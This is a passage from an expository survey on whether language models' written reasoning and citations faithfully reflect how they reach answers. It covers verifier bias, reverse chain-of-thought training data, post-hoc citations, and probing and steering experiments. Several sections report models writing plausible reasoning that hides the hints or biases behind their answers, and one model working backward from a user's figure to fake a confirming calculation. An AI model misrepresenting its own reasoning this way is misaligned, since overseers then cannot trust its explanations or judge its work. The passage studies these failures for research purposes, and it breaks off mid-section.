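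They then trained another verifier on the winners of a tournament in which the language model repeatedly compared two solutions with correct answers and kept the one with better reasoning. This verifier picked the valid solution 39.0% of the time. In a separate experiment, they gradually replaced ordinary training examples with solutions whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved. The verifier got better at picking valid reasoning but picked correct answers at almost the same rate. A verifier can therefore be good at finding right answers but not sound reasoning, and users who learn to trust its answers may trust its explanations too much.

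Newer models also reach right answers by invalid reasoning, though less often. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from a range of models to 2,500 science, mathematics and engineering problems. Human annotators found that 16.98% of the responses had a correct answer and a flawed derivation. As an illustration, the paper describes a response that correctly gives the area of a circle with a radius of 2 as $4\pi$ but uses the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$. The two formulas happen to give the same number at that radius.

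### When the judge knows the answer

A verifier that can solve the problem might catch such mistakes more easily. But it might also check that the final answer is right and then judge the reasoning too leniently. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, call this answer confirmation bias. They made 1,001 flawed solutions with correct answers by damaging the reasoning in sound solutions to mathematics problems. For some, they left out a fact the problem needed, shuffled the steps or removed an essential one. For others, a language model wrote a circular argument that merely asserted the answer in academic language.

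Nine language models graded these solutions from 0 to 3 and were told to judge only the reasoning. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was correct, o1 caught only 25.2% of flawed solutions and GPT-5 caught 51.6%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The 195 people tested solved 80.8% of problems and caught 74.5% of flawed solutions with correct answers.

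These figures don't isolate the effect of the answer. The people worked only on problems from the easier set. The solutions with wrong answers contained other kinds of mistakes, such as wrong formulas and bad arithmetic, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. All the models did poorly on missing steps, and people did little better than chance. Graders were told to penalise logical leaps, but none of the six worked examples shows a missing step, so some graders may have thought the missing step was too obvious to write down.

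In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This flipped 50.5% to 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. When they instead left the text alone and replaced the models' activations at the answer with those from the altered version, 52.2% to 85.6% flipped. The reasoning was equally flawed in both versions, so the final answer had affected the verdicts.

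The graders' written reasoning suggests how this happens. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he travelled between the stops. The damaged solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25 without using the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap, but wrote that the student must have "internally used" the missing figure, and accepted the solution. GPT 6 Astra accepted a circular solution to another problem after crediting the student with an equation that the student hadn't written. But these texts are explanations too, and might not report what determined the grade.

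Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. For one model, it distinguished sound reasoning from flawed reasoning 89% of the time, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The probe was trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly, so it may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound. Even when the training included accepted flawed solutions, a probe did little better than chance on them, which suggests that the model had no easily readable record of those flaws.

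### A wrong answer or a mismatch?

Adding 1 to the final answer can also make a solution contradict itself. If a solution says "12 + 5 = 17" and then gives the answer as 18, a judge can reject it for that mismatch without knowing the right answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tried to separate the effect of the contradiction from that of the wrong answer. They audited CoT-Pass@k, a score that counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's $k$ attempts has a correct answer and reasoning that a language model approves. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics tests in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made several altered copies of each. The table gives the share that each judge accepted.

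| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge, but a wrong final answer had a large effect on V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. Both were more lenient when the wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though this made the reasoning worse, so some of their rejections had been due to the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. Most of V4-Flash's rejections remained, which is consistent with it working out the answer itself. But replacing a number throughout a solution can also produce false equations such as "12 + 5 = 18", and these may have caused some of the remaining rejections.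 R1-distill, the judge used by the score's designers, accepted most wrong answers whether or not they also appeared in the reasoning.

The altered numbers may have looked like typos, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps relied on them. But if a judge approves the damaged solutions as often as the intact ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this kind of damage. This also affects the score. Requiring the judge's approval lowered the scores of an older generation of models by an average of 19.7 points, but those of a newer generation by only 4.1. For the newer models, the score mostly counts correct answers, which can be done without a judge.

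Wang and colleagues gave eight verifiers the correct answer and scored them on responses with correct answers but flawed derivations. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, recognised 45.92% of these as flawed, and CompassVerifier, which its developers built to compare answers, recognised 4.66%. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only responses on which GPT-OSS-120B gave different verdicts in repeated trials. They also instructed general-purpose models to presume that a derivation was correct unless they found a fundamental error. Stronger models outside this group did better on the benchmark as a whole, where the best gave the right overall verdict 88.56% of the time.

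The reasoning also influences the verdict on the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning that had led to them. On one set of questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B, a small judge, accepted from about 50% to about 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 29% to 8%, but its acceptance of correct answers also fell, from about 91% to 56%. Reranking relies on a verifier that reads the answer and the reasoning together, so a high score may reflect the influence of either one on how the verifier judged the other.

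### Requiring both directions

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires a solution to pass two checks. The backward check tests the answer against the conditions in the question. The forward check goes through the main claims in the reasoning in order and tests whether each follows from the question and the earlier claims. If a check fails, the system revises either the solution or the check. A revised solution has to pass both checks again, because the earlier results applied to the previous version.

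Seven model configurations averaged 45.6% accuracy on 170 competition problems before any checking. The average rose to 54.4% with the backward check alone, 61.4% with the forward check alone, and 65.7% with both, so each check caught mistakes that the other missed. These figures measure the accuracy of final answers, and the researchers didn't report how often the reasoning was valid in the solutions that passed. The forward check receives the final answer along with the reasoning, so it could suffer from the bias that Sun and colleagues describe.

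Revision also makes it harder to tell how the system found its answer. Suppose the model first writes solution D. Its answer of 17 passes the backward check, but the forward check rejects the subtraction, so the system replaces D with the reasoning in A. The user receives a sound argument for 17, but the model wrote it after reaching 17 in another way, so it is a worse account of the answer's origin than D was.

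### Hiding the answer from the verifier

If knowing the answer biases the judge, an obvious remedy is to have a verifier score the steps without the answer. Many step verifiers already nearly do this. When one scores "5 × 4 = 20" in solution D, it has only the question and that step, so the 17 that comes later can't affect the score.

Sun and colleagues tested one such verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5. This caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. Much of this gap probably comes from the different kinds of flaws in the two groups, though it looks like the same bias. The verifier caught 91% of circular arguments but only 49% of missing steps, which are hard to detect by scoring the steps that remain. In the solutions with wrong answers, the lowest score so far had on average dropped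 below 0.5 before the midpoint of the reasoning, usually well before a final answer appears, so the steps themselves must have lowered the scores. A better test would give the verifier the same flawed reasoning with a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

The answer can still influence a step verifier that never sees it, through the labels used in training. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, then label the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. Suppose a strong model continues from "5 × 4 = 20" eight times. In six of the continuations, it starts again with the correct number of bags, 3, and gets the right answer, 17. The step then gets a score of 0.75, although it is wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that labels like this teach step verifiers to overlook flaws that a strong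 model can repair. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training verifiers on different labels.

A capable verifier can also solve the problem independently. Some of the graders in the same study did so before they looked at the student's steps, so deleting the last line of each solution wouldn't have hidden the answer from them. In a problem as easy as the one about the apples, "12 + 5" reveals the answer even without the last line. Hiding the answer is most likely to help when the verifier can follow each step but can't easily solve the whole problem.

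Even a verifier that judged every step perfectly would establish only that the steps are valid. Suppose the model had seen the apple problem many times in training, settled on 17 before writing anything, and then produced the reasoning in solution A. The verifier would give it full marks because every step is correct. It would give the same marks if the model had worked out 17 by multiplying 3 by 4 and adding 5. The score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about which of these happened.

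## What happens when a model is given the answer and asked for the reasoning?

A model can write sound reasoning for an answer it reached another way, and it can also write reasoning for an answer it never chose. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, someone gives a model a question and its answer and asks for the reasoning that connects them. The answer usually comes from a textbook, a person or another model. For the apple problem, the prompt would contain the question and the number 17.

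Developers give a model the answer and ask for the reasoning mainly to make training data. Models learn to reason step by step partly by imitating worked solutions. Many datasets pair questions with correct answers, but few include the working, which is slow and expensive for people to write. Developers therefore have a model write it. They then remove the answer from the prompt and train a second model, the student, to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question alone. The student is often a copy of the model that wrote the reasoning.

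### A hint for the questions a model gets wrong

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the step that later methods build on. The researchers had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reason through a set of training questions. They trained the model on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. This loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from the questions it keeps getting wrong. For those questions, the researchers marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for the reasoning again, a step they called rationalization. If the new reasoning ended in the correct answer, they added it to the training data without the marked answer.

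This step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on school mathematics problems. It helped most visibly with addition, where the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of mastering one length before the next.

The only check on the reasoning was whether it ended in the right answer. One question asked where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. In a version that also included hints during training, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was "train station". That answer was marked as correct, so the text would pass even though its reasoning supports a different option.

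### The case for showing the answer

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, give a mathematical argument for reasoning conditioned on the answer. They treat the reasoning as a latent variable, which is something that affects the data but doesn't appear in it. The training data contain the question $Q$ and answer $A$ but not the reasoning $R$, so the probability of the correct answer is a sum over everything the model might write in between:

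$$P(A \mid Q) = \sum_R P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)$$

Training should make this probability as high as possible. Phan and colleagues assume that the reasoning fully determines the answer, so each piece of reasoning leads to $A$ either always or never. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights $\theta$, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q) = \sum_R P(R \mid Q, A)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(R \mid Q)$$

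Training should make each piece of reasoning more probable given the question alone, in proportion to how probable it is given both the question and the answer. Reasoning sampled with the answer known is therefore the right training data under this rule.

In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that reasoning conditioned on the correct answer is better on average than reasoning produced without it. They score each piece of reasoning by the probability that it leads to the correct answer. Suppose half of a model's reasoning scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1, for an average of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the correct answer multiplies the probability of each piece by its score divided by the average. The higher-scoring half now makes up 90% of the reasoning, and the average score rises to 0.82. In general, if $\mu$ is the original average and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores,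 the new average is $\mu + \sigma^2/\mu$, which is never lower than $\mu$.

They also tried this on 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had failed in eight attempts each. Given the answers, it wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged valid for 28 of the questions. That count may be too high, since in experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 accepted nearly half of the flawed solutions that reached correct answers. But training with this approach raised the small model's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 21.5% to 40.9%, compared with 35.4% for a strong method that used the answers only to mark the model's attempts.

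### What the argument requires

The formula requires samples of the reasoning that leads to the answer when the model sees only the question. A model asked to justify 17 might instead begin "We need to get to 17", which it would almost never write without the answer in its prompt. Its reasoning is a substitute for those samples, so Lin and colleagues' proof that the average score rises doesn't automatically apply. Bad reasoning can also score high, since a text that just asserts the answer makes that answer very probable.

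One way to get the right distribution is to have the model reason without the answer many times and keep only the attempts that succeed. Phan and colleagues base their training method on this. They start with one piece of reasoning per question, produced with the answer as a hint, and replace it whenever the model reaches the correct answer unaided. But for questions the model never solves, only the hinted reasoning is available, and developers most want hints for these questions.

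The other way is to correct for the hint. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, give each piece of hinted reasoning the weight

$$\rho = \frac{P(R \mid Q)}{P_{\text{hint}}(R \mid Q, A)} \times P(A \mid Q, R)$$

The fraction is the probability of writing the reasoning without the hint, divided by the probability of writing it with the hint. Suppose a text that opens with "We need to get to 17" has a probability of 0.1% without the hint and 30% with it, while an ordinary solution has a probability of 2% without the hint and 4% with it. If both always lead to 17, their weights are 1/300 and 1/2, so the ordinary solution counts 150 times as much.

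A piece of reasoning may contain thousands of tokens, which makes this fraction vary so much that training becomes unstable. Zhou and colleagues therefore take its $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and acknowledge that this adds some bias. The bias can be large. If both texts in the example are 1,000 tokens long, their weights become about 0.994 and 0.999, and the correction almost disappears. But they also train the hinted writer to imitate successful reasoning written without a hint, which leaves less to correct.

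Weights also can't add kinds of reasoning that the model never writes when given the answer. If a model that can see the answer 17 always goes straight to it, its explanations will contain no wrong starts that it notices and corrects, so the student can't learn from them how to recover from a mistake. STaR used no such weights, and Phan and colleagues describe it as a biased version of the latent-variable method.

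### Using the answer only for scoring

A model can also use the answer to score reasoning that it wrote without it. In InTRO, the method that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Token Rationality Optimization*, developed, the model first reasons from the question alone, and the system keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer. At each position in these texts, it samples several possible next tokens and gives each one the weight

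$$w_t = \frac{P(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t})}{P(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t})}$$

This fraction is the reverse of Zhou and colleagues', because here the model writes the reasoning without the hint. If the word "bags" has a probability of 20% without the answer and 60% with it, its weight is 3, and training favours it. The system caps the weights at 200 so that a few tokens don't dominate.

Across six mathematics tests, InTRO raised the average accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model from 32.9% to 39.6%, the relative gain that the paper reports as "up to 20%". GRPO, a standard method that rewards whole solutions for correct answers, reached 36.2%. InTRO still uses the prompted model as a stand-in for the distribution that the mathematics requires. But the model might have written every word in the training texts without the answer, so a sentence like "We need to get to 17" is rarely there to be given a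 high weight.

### The cost of writing towards an answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much harm training on answer-conditioned reasoning can do. They had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 mathematics problems, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer and a request to reach it. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. The table shows the accuracy of these copies on 500 competition problems, along with that of copies trained on reasoning written under a gentler instruction.

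| Reasoning used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 95.2% |
| Written without the answer | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |

On harder olympiad problems, accuracy was 71.7% after training on reasoning written without the answer and 44.4% after training on reasoning written towards it. Two instructions with more neutral wording reduced the drop in accuracy on the competition problems to about one percentage point, so most of the harm came from asking the model to work towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer.

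These results don't contradict the latent-variable argument. The first way to get the distribution it requires is to write reasoning without the answer and keep the attempts that succeed, and this did no harm. The drop to 78.9% shows how far a prompted model's reasoning can be from that distribution, even when every text ends in the right answer.

The clearest sign of the difference was how early the answer appeared. It came in the first fifth of the text in 47% of the reasoning written towards the answer, compared with 27% of the reasoning written without it. Training on only the texts with an early answer gave 64.2% accuracy, which rose to 88.8% when Lee and colleagues deleted the line in each text that first stated the answer. On new problems, without being given the answer, the student trained on reasoning written towards the answer stated its own answer early more often than the other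 student did, even on problems that both solved.

Giving hints only for failed problems, as STaR does, lowered the score by 4.0 points. Zelikman and colleagues saw gains with this approach, but their model was very weak and had much to learn from any reasonable example, while Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all the test problems. In addition, STaR's largest gain on a standard test was on multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found no drop.

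### Three measures of dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly such reasoning depends on the answer, which they call "anchoring". They took questions that people had asked chatbots and had a strong model write the answers. These answers are whole responses, such as a plan or a piece of advice, so they contain many more details to copy than a number does. The researchers measured anchoring in three ways.

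Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\min(\text{tf}_R(w), \text{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_A(w)}$$

The sums cover the answer's content words that are not in the question. $\text{tf}_R(w)$ and $\text{tf}_A(w)$ are the number of times word $w$ appears in the reasoning and in the answer, and $\text{idf}(w)$ gives rarer words more weight.

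Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in uncertainty about the next token when the answer is visible:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \left[ H(r_t \mid Q, r_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, r_{<t}) \right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If four next tokens are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If the answer narrows them to two equally likely tokens, the entropy falls to 1 bit, and that position contributes 1 to the sum. A text can have high trajectory anchoring without containing any of the answer's words.

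Probabilistic anchoring is how far the reasoning makes the answer predictable:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability per token of the answer, and the researchers limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the model needs an average of 2 bits per token to predict the answer from the question alone, and 1.5 bits after reading the reasoning, the score is 0.25.

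Good reasoning should also make its answer predictable, so a high score on this last measure isn't always a fault. "12 + 5" makes 17 almost certain, whether or not the writer knew the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore compare their results with reasoning written from the question alone, which scores roughly 0 on the scale below. The methods they tested typically score about 50.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
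|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

### Why hiding the answer backfired

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in its reasoning but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model hiding an answer likewise has to keep track of what would reveal it, so the answer could influence every sentence, including those that don't mention it.

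This explanation is plausible, but the measure shows only that the finished text is easier to predict for a model that can see the answer, not that the writer was monitoring itself. The effect was also much smaller on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with the stronger wording. Peng and colleagues had earlier used a different measure, based on how uncertainty rises and falls through a text. They abandoned it partly because it was sensitive to length, and the apparent harm from hiding the answer hadn't held up when they added a better baseline. The safer conclusion is that hiding the answer doesn't remove its influence.

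The effects on students were mixed. For one 8-billion-parameter student, reasoning written under the stronger instruction raised its score on a test of open-ended requests from 50.8 to 52.8 but lowered its score on long conversations from 38.2 to 33.0. Lin and colleagues also instructed their model to hide its access to the answer, and still got good results. But the instruction was not their only safeguard, because their training also penalised differences between the reasoning the model wrote with the answer and the reasoning it would write without the answer.

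### Planning the reasoning first

In Peng and colleagues' alternative, the model first writes a skeleton of its reasoning. Each step in the skeleton has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short summary of its purpose. The summary can be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then expands the skeleton into full reasoning, which gives it something to follow other than the answer. All three measures fell, and the share of texts with low scores on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%.

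Students also did better. In the strongest version, the researchers first trained a separate model to write skeletons and reasoning reliably, then trained the students on its output. Results were up to 10 points better than with the instructions to hide the answer. The 8-billion-parameter student's score on open-ended requests rose to 59.5, or to 56.3 without the separately trained model. But on olympiad mathematics, the same student's score fell from 70.0% before this training to 33.3% with ordinary reverse reasoning and 44.2% with the best skeleton method, so the skeletons reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. The training questions contained little mathematics of that kind, which probably explains part of the loss.

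The model still sees the answer while it writes both the skeleton and the full reasoning. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through the skeleton, but not on how much the model can take directly from the answer when it writes the full reasoning. Even the limit on the skeleton is loose. A choice among eight tags can carry 3 bits, so the tags in a ten-step skeleton could carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one of a billion answers. A skeleton that contains no numbers could therefore still encode a numerical answer, though there is no evidence that the model does this.

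### Does the reasoning support the answer?

A writer who knows that an answer is right can still give a poor explanation of why. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* tests this on HotpotQA/R4C and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, and a full explanation would have to name both the director and the birthplace. Both sets include reference reasoning, which makes it possible to check each step as well as the final answer.

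*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* reports that models' explanations of known correct answers often failed to match the reference, even on questions the same models had answered correctly without help. The explanations left out key facts, followed faulty lines of reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving the models the supporting evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C but less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

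A mismatch with the reference is a reason for caution about training on an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. If a model had guessed the birthplace because it often appears alongside the film's title, a faithful explanation would describe that guess and so wouldn't match the reference.

### Useful for training, but not a report

In reverse chain-of-thought generation, the model often explains an answer it didn't choose. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the answers came with the problems. In STaR, the model was given the correct answer as a hint on questions it had got wrong, so if it had answered "airport", it then wrote an argument for "train station". That argument may be sound and may teach a student something useful, but it can't be a faithful explanation of the model's choice, because the model chose "airport".

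Some prompts also ask for a false account of how the text was written. Lin and colleagues' prompt required reasoning that would "read as a genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery", without any hint that the writer had seen the answer. This makes sense for training, because the student won't have the answer and needs examples of how to work without it. But a reader would be wrong to take any such example as a record of how its writer found the answer.

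Even if the samples came exactly from the distribution that the latent-variable argument requires, we could learn nothing from them about a particular run. Better performance after training shows only that the texts were useful examples, and invented reasoning can also be useful for training.

### Citations found after the answer

Citations raise a similar problem, although here the model itself wrote the claim being cited. Many systems search for documents, answer a question and cite a document after each claim. Readers may take the citation to mean both that the document supports the claim and that the claim came from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

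Suppose a model gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports this. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model produced the answer from its training and then found a matching document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is the same. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for sources. Wallat and colleagues call these systems' citations unfaithful by design, since the search played no part in producing the answer.

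When a model writes a claim and its citation together, researchers have to test whether the two are connected. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from the model's answer into a document it hadn't cited, then ran the model again. They concluded that models had attached up to 57% of citations to answers after the fact. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

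This happened with 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the original test used a different model and counted only cases in which the copied words reappeared in the new answer. In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to documents that the model had already cited for other claims. The model cited these documents again 79% to 90% of the time, but the control showed that the added words hadn't raised the rate, since the model had cited all of the documents without them.

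Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. These models' citations followed the copied words about as often as those of the model they were trained from, though one did slightly worse. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 7 percentage points, so smaller improvements remain possible. But rewarding correct answers does not specifically encourage a model to cite the document it used.

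A citation that moves shows that matching words can determine which document the model cites. The original citation may still have been faithful, since the model may have used the article about Ledger the first time, and the edited cartoon summary did contain part of the claim. A citation that doesn't move could still be unfaithful, because the model could have produced the name of the actor who played the Joker without using any of the documents, then cited the article about Ledger both times because it was the best match. To find out whether the article influenced the answer, researchers would have to remove it or change what it says about the role, and see whether the answer changes.

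## Is the answer already fixed when a model starts to reason?

When a model reasons before it answers, nobody has given it an answer to justify. Given the apple problem, it writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17" and then answers 17. But it has processed the whole question before it writes the first word, and its activations at that point may already determine that the answer will be 17. If they do, the reasoning is post-hoc even though it comes before the answer.

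"Already fixed" can mean that the model would give the same answer without any reasoning, or that it would give the same answer whatever the reasoning contained. The second claim is much stronger, and most of the evidence concerns only the first.

### Planted influences

The early tests put an influence into the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. For example, a model can become more likely to choose option A if A is the answer to every worked example in the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that models given biased prompts could write plausible reasoning for the biased answer without mentioning the bias. Training models to reason at length didn't remove the problem. Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into test questions and found that models revealed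 their use of the hints in less than 20% of cases.

These tests show that the reasoning left out a cause of the answer, but not when the model settled on the answer. A bias towards A could fix the answer at the start, or it could affect which facts the model writes down, so that the answer follows from them.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, studied one such influence inside a model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A user asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to check a calculation that involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backward from the user's 4 to a cosine that would produce it. The written steps, however, look like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's answer. This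 is a single case, and the answer was in the prompt, but it shows that a model can choose an intermediate step to suit a conclusion.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half was probably post-hoc. They also inserted mistakes, paraphrased the reasoning and replaced it with filler. They cautioned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can still be unfaithful, though in fewer ways.

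For a study of model size, they used a simpler measure: how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. If $a_0(x)$ is its answer to question $x$ without reasoning and $a_1(x)$ its answer with reasoning, the score over $n$ questions is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{x : a_0(x) = a_1(x)\}$$

A high score suggests that the model didn't need the reasoning. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the score was lowest at 13 billion and rose again for larger models. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task only when they are capable enough but not too capable.

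Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three other model families and found two problems with the measure. One is that weak models often favour one letter regardless of the question. If a model picks A on 90% of questions both with and without reasoning, its two sets of answers must match on at least 80% of questions, even if it can't work out the right answers. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the score by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options.

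The second problem is that the corrected score, though much lower for weak models, now closely followed accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation. A model that gets 95% of questions right both with and without reasoning must give the same answer on at least 90% of them, whatever part the reasoning played. The score may therefore reflect how easy the questions are for the model more than how it answers them.

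Accuracy also complicates detecting individual cases. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared detection methods with human annotations of unfaithful reasoning. They measured each method by AUC, the probability that it scores a random unfaithful example higher than a random faithful one, so guessing gets 0.5. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, at least as high as any metric designed to detect unfaithfulness, because 69% of the reasoning marked unfaithful had led to a wrong answer. Among wrong answers alone, no such metric did detectably better than chance. A language model used as a judge did better, scoring 0.679 on wrong answers and 0.830 on correct ones.

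But the annotators couldn't see inside the models either. They may have marked some reasoning as unfaithful because it was bad, the weakness Jacovi and Goldberg saw in using human ratings to measure faithfulness.

### Reading the answer before the first word

Researchers can use a probe to look for a model's answer before the model generates any reasoning. Cox and colleagues did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The questions were whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

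Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. For 500 training questions of each kind, they averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction in the space of possible activations:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe then scores a new question by how closely the model's activations point in that direction. The researchers randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning, not just its letter. The table compares the probes' results on 500 new questions of each kind with the accuracy gain from reasoning, averaged over the five models.

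| Question type | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Average accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

The probes predicted answers almost perfectly on tasks where reasoning helped little, and did worst on logical deduction, where it helped most. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out their deduction answers while they write. But reasoning helped almost as much with sport, where most of the probes did well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, improving from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its final answers were also the easiest to predict beforehand. Its activations may have contained information about the answer that it couldn't use without writing.

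A high AUC also doesn't show that the model has made a decision. If a model usually answers correctly, anything in its activations that distinguishes anachronistic sentences from ordinary ones will predict its answers. When Cox and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible". They believe the probes detect concepts like these rather than a separate record of the chosen answer. Recognising that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima settles the answer early, but a good explanation would also mention it.

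### Pushing a model towards the other answer

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of $w$ to its activations at every token it wrote:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

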